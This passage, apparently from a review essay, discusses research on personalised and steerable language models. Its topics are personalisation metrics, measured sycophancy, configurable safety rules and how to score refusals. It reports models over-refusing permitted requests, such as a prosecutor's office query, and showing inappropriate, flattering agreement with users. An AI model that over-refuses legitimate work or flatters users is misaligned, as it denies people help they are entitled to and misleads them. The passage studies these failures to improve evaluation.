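| Useful-item recall | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
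| Free of sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The paper reports average losses of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, which are the differences in percentage points between the first and last columns. The profile caused most of the loss.

A model without a profile has no personal details to mention, so it automatically scores 100 in the first row. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 on this measure and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6, so a profile doesn't inevitably lead to irrelevant references. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3% in the three models that Wang and colleagues tested on mathematics and general knowledge.

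The loss of useful options is potentially more serious, but recall favours long lists. Suppose 12 of 20 suggestions would help the patient. A response that lists all 20 has a recall of 100%, even though eight of them are useless to her. She would probably prefer a response with only the five most helpful suggestions, which has a recall of 42%. Recall should therefore be paired with another measure, such as the share of listed suggestions that are useful.

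Wang and colleagues also report that the omissions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health, which suggests stereotyping. However, their formula measures the share of everyone in a group for whom an option is both useful and missing. If an option is useful to 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, and the model leaves it out half the time for everybody, the rates are 40% and 10%, even though the model treats both groups alike. Dividing instead by the number of people for whom the option is useful would fix this.

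The sycophancy score has a different problem, because personalisation is often meant to move responses towards a user's preferences. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of responses flipped to the opposite side, which would be right for a question about holidays but not for one about drug interactions. Their test with Reddit posts is more convincing because it has an outside standard. The posts' writers asked whether they had behaved badly, and other readers had decided that they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the writer 67.5% of the time without a profile, and Wang and colleagues report a further increase of 19.5% with one.

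They also had the model first consider whether the personal information was needed. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references from 15.6 to 91.0, but its recall only from 30.6 to 38.9. A developer who checked only for irrelevant references would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved.

### When agreement is wrong

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement, each aimed at a particular synthetic user, and labelled the validity of the claims in advance. Their automated grader matched human labels on about 92% of examples.

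Placing the matching user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Every model got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another user's profile made little difference, which is good evidence that the content of the profile matters. But the researchers had written each message for the matching user, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary questions.

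The seven points and the 62 in the study by Wang and colleagues measure different things. One figure counts answers that endorse something they should have challenged, while the other rates any movement towards the user's preferences. If the patient says that her tablets make her tired and the model agrees, the model may be right.

The same distinction matters for a common explanation of sycophancy, that human raters prefer agreeable answers and so train models to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three preference datasets. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

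| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

They conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the margin favoring agreement was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. A dataset's overall margin is therefore a poor guide to whether it rewards inappropriate agreement.

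Automated judges can also encourage sycophancy. The researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading guides for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded responses that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-3B with guides that emphasised each of 20 values and with guides that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with guides for the values and 36.9% with guides for their opposites. The gap is small, and the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. With 20 random values, emphasising the value sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it. But the gap for the chosen values grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000, so a longer run might widen it further.

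Agreement also depends on what the user wants the model to do. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models questions with and without a description of a random synthetic user. An LLM judge compared the two answers, so 50% means the description made no difference. On requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of how the user had framed the problem in only 27%. In moral disputes, personalised answers were more validating, but there was no consistent change in how they assigned blame. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.

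So personalisation made advice warmer and more likely to challenge the user. This is encouraging, but the advice questions had lost their background details, so an answer had almost nothing except the description to use in reinterpreting the problem. Since the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random, Wang and colleagues might class some of these challenges as irrelevant personalisation.

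Openness in a debate isn't necessarily a loss either, because a good argument should change a debater's mind. Kelley and Riedl's longer test has a clearer standard. A model had to defend a user's long-term goal for ten rounds against what she wanted at the moment, much as the patient might want to choose her treatment carefully but not want to hear any numbers today. The model gave in more often when rebuttals drew on the user's supposed personal experience, but not when it only knew her profile. Those rebuttals also contained different arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of personal detail from that of more persuasive arguments.

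### Helpfulness within the rules

What counts as safe can depend on the setting. A game studio might allow violent scenes but forbid severed limbs, and a publisher might forbid any mention of alcohol. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) put such rules into the prompt and tested whether models adapted to them. For each response, $h$ is its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and $f$ is 1 if it obeys the rules in force and −1 if it breaks them. The CoSA-Score is the average of $h \times f$. A helpful answer therefore contributes a positive value if it obeys the rules and a negative value if it breaks them, while a refusal contributes zero. The published formula adds up the results for each set of rules without dividing by the number of prompts, but the reported scores are clearly averages.

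They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on many synthetic rule sets and held back three types of content: weapons, drugs and sexual material. On rule sets involving these, the original model scored 0.09 with the rules in its prompt, and the trained model scored 0.29. Helpful answers within the rules increased from 14.7% to 42.8%, but helpful answers that broke the rules also increased, from 2.9% to 8.0%. The score alone doesn't show that second increase. The game studio might accept more violations in return for more helpful answers, but a company that makes stories for small children probably wouldn't.

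Two later benchmarks deal with refusals differently. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpecBench, which has 1,500 prompts in five settings, such as children's stories and health education. An answer scores zero if it breaks any safety rule. Otherwise it scores $0.3 + 0.7b$, where $b$ is the share of the other requirements that it meets, so a safe but useless answer still scores 0.3. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often a model refuses requests that the active rules forbid and how often it refuses other requests, which is over-refusal.

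The choice of score can determine which model looks better. Suppose the rules allow five of ten requests and forbid the other five. Assume also that a helpful answer meets all of SpecBench's other requirements and a refusal meets none of them.

| Invented model | CoSA-Score | SpecBench score | Correct refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps if allowed, refuses if forbidden | 0.5 | 0.65 | 100% | 0% |
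| Refuses everything | 0 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Helps with everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Helps if allowed, otherwise adapts the answer to the rules | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

CoSA-Score can't distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that helps with everything. The refusal rates can, but they can't distinguish a model that ignores the rules from one that works within them, for example by writing a requested story about a bar in which the bar serves juice. A developer needs the refusal rates and a separate check on whether each answer obeys the rules.

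In real models, stricter rules often bring more over-refusal. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that adding a written safety policy to the prompt of Llama-3.2-3B cut its average rate of unsafe answers from 19.3% to 8.2%. But the model's score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 92.0 to 68.8. Several rules at once are harder to follow. Peng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly refused 76.7% of forbidden requests with one rule in the prompt and 44.5% with four, while over-refusal rose from 10.2% to 13.9%. Learned control tokens, short trained inputs that stand for each rule, achieved nearly 100% correct refusals and under 5% over-refusal. But they were trained on the same five kinds of content they were tested on, so this doesn't show that they would work for a new rule.

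Safety can also depend on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that judges that knew a user's circumstances gave different safety ratings from judges that didn't. For example, an explanation of fasting could be safe for most readers but dangerous for a reader who takes insulin.

### Is a refusal a failure or a correct limit?

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) examined what six models do when they don't follow a request. He used 100 prompts to press each model to write something that mildly conflicted with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. Other models sorted the responses into six types: full compliance, compliance with a disclaimer, partial compliance, refusal with an alternative, flat refusal, and a clarifying question.

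Claude Opus 4.7 refused and offered an alternative on 91 prompts, GPT-5 on 89, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 23 and Llama-3.3-70B on 12. These refusals don't reflect a general inability to follow instructions, because every model adopted a requested format on at least 18 of 20 style prompts. A score for reaching the target would probably rank Claude Opus 4.7 as far less steerable than Llama on these prompts, without showing that Claude had usually offered an alternative. Jalal-Kamali argues instead that such a score would make the models look similar.

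There is a good case for counting refusals as failures, because a developer who sets a legitimate preference and gets a refusal hasn't got what she asked for. In one example from *Controllable Safety Alignment*, the rules for a public prosecutor's office allowed discussion of bias in how offenders choose victims, but Llama-3.1-8B still refused to suggest why all the targets in a case were male students of colour. Excusing refusals would also reward models for avoiding difficult requests. On SpecBench, Llama-3.2-1B had a higher safety score than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 (79 against 68), but it met only 27% of the other requirements, while the larger model met 69%.

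But a model shouldn't follow every possible setting. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a policy that forbids refusal, and reports that its own reward model was the only one of three that adapted to it. That counts as successful steering, but an assistant that obeyed such a policy would have to answer the most dangerous requests. Other people's interests also matter, since a cruel message affects whoever receives it, whereas the patient's wish for short explanations mainly affects her. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of steerable pluralism leaves open which attributes are acceptable, so a low score on an unacceptable one isn't a defect.

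The two views conflict only if a benchmark combines all refusals into one number. Suppose it has 80 requests with permitted settings and 20 with forbidden ones. One model refuses all 20 forbidden requests and 10 permitted ones. Another refuses 30 permitted requests and follows every forbidden one. Both follow 70% of all 100 requests, but the first follows 87.5% of the permitted ones and the second follows 62.5%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) takes a similar approach to ordinary safety tests, measuring over-refusal and harmful compliance together in 21 models.

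To score the two separately, someone has to decide which settings are permitted before the test, without looking at what the models do. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues propose a process that could supply this list. Authorised users submit their rules, the model's provider reviews them and changes them if necessary, and ordinary users can't alter them. Evaluators should then calculate steering error only on the permitted requests that the model answered, and report it with the share of permitted requests answered. The share is needed because a model could lower its steering error by refusing the hardest requests.

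People will still disagree about some settings, including many of Jalal-Kamali's unkind messages. A benchmark can report those separately, under both a strict and a permissive list, and record what the model did instead of complying. Suppose the patient asks for an explanation that doesn't mention side effects. A refusal and a short, gentle answer that mentions only the dangerous side effect both break her setting, but she would be much better off with the short answer.
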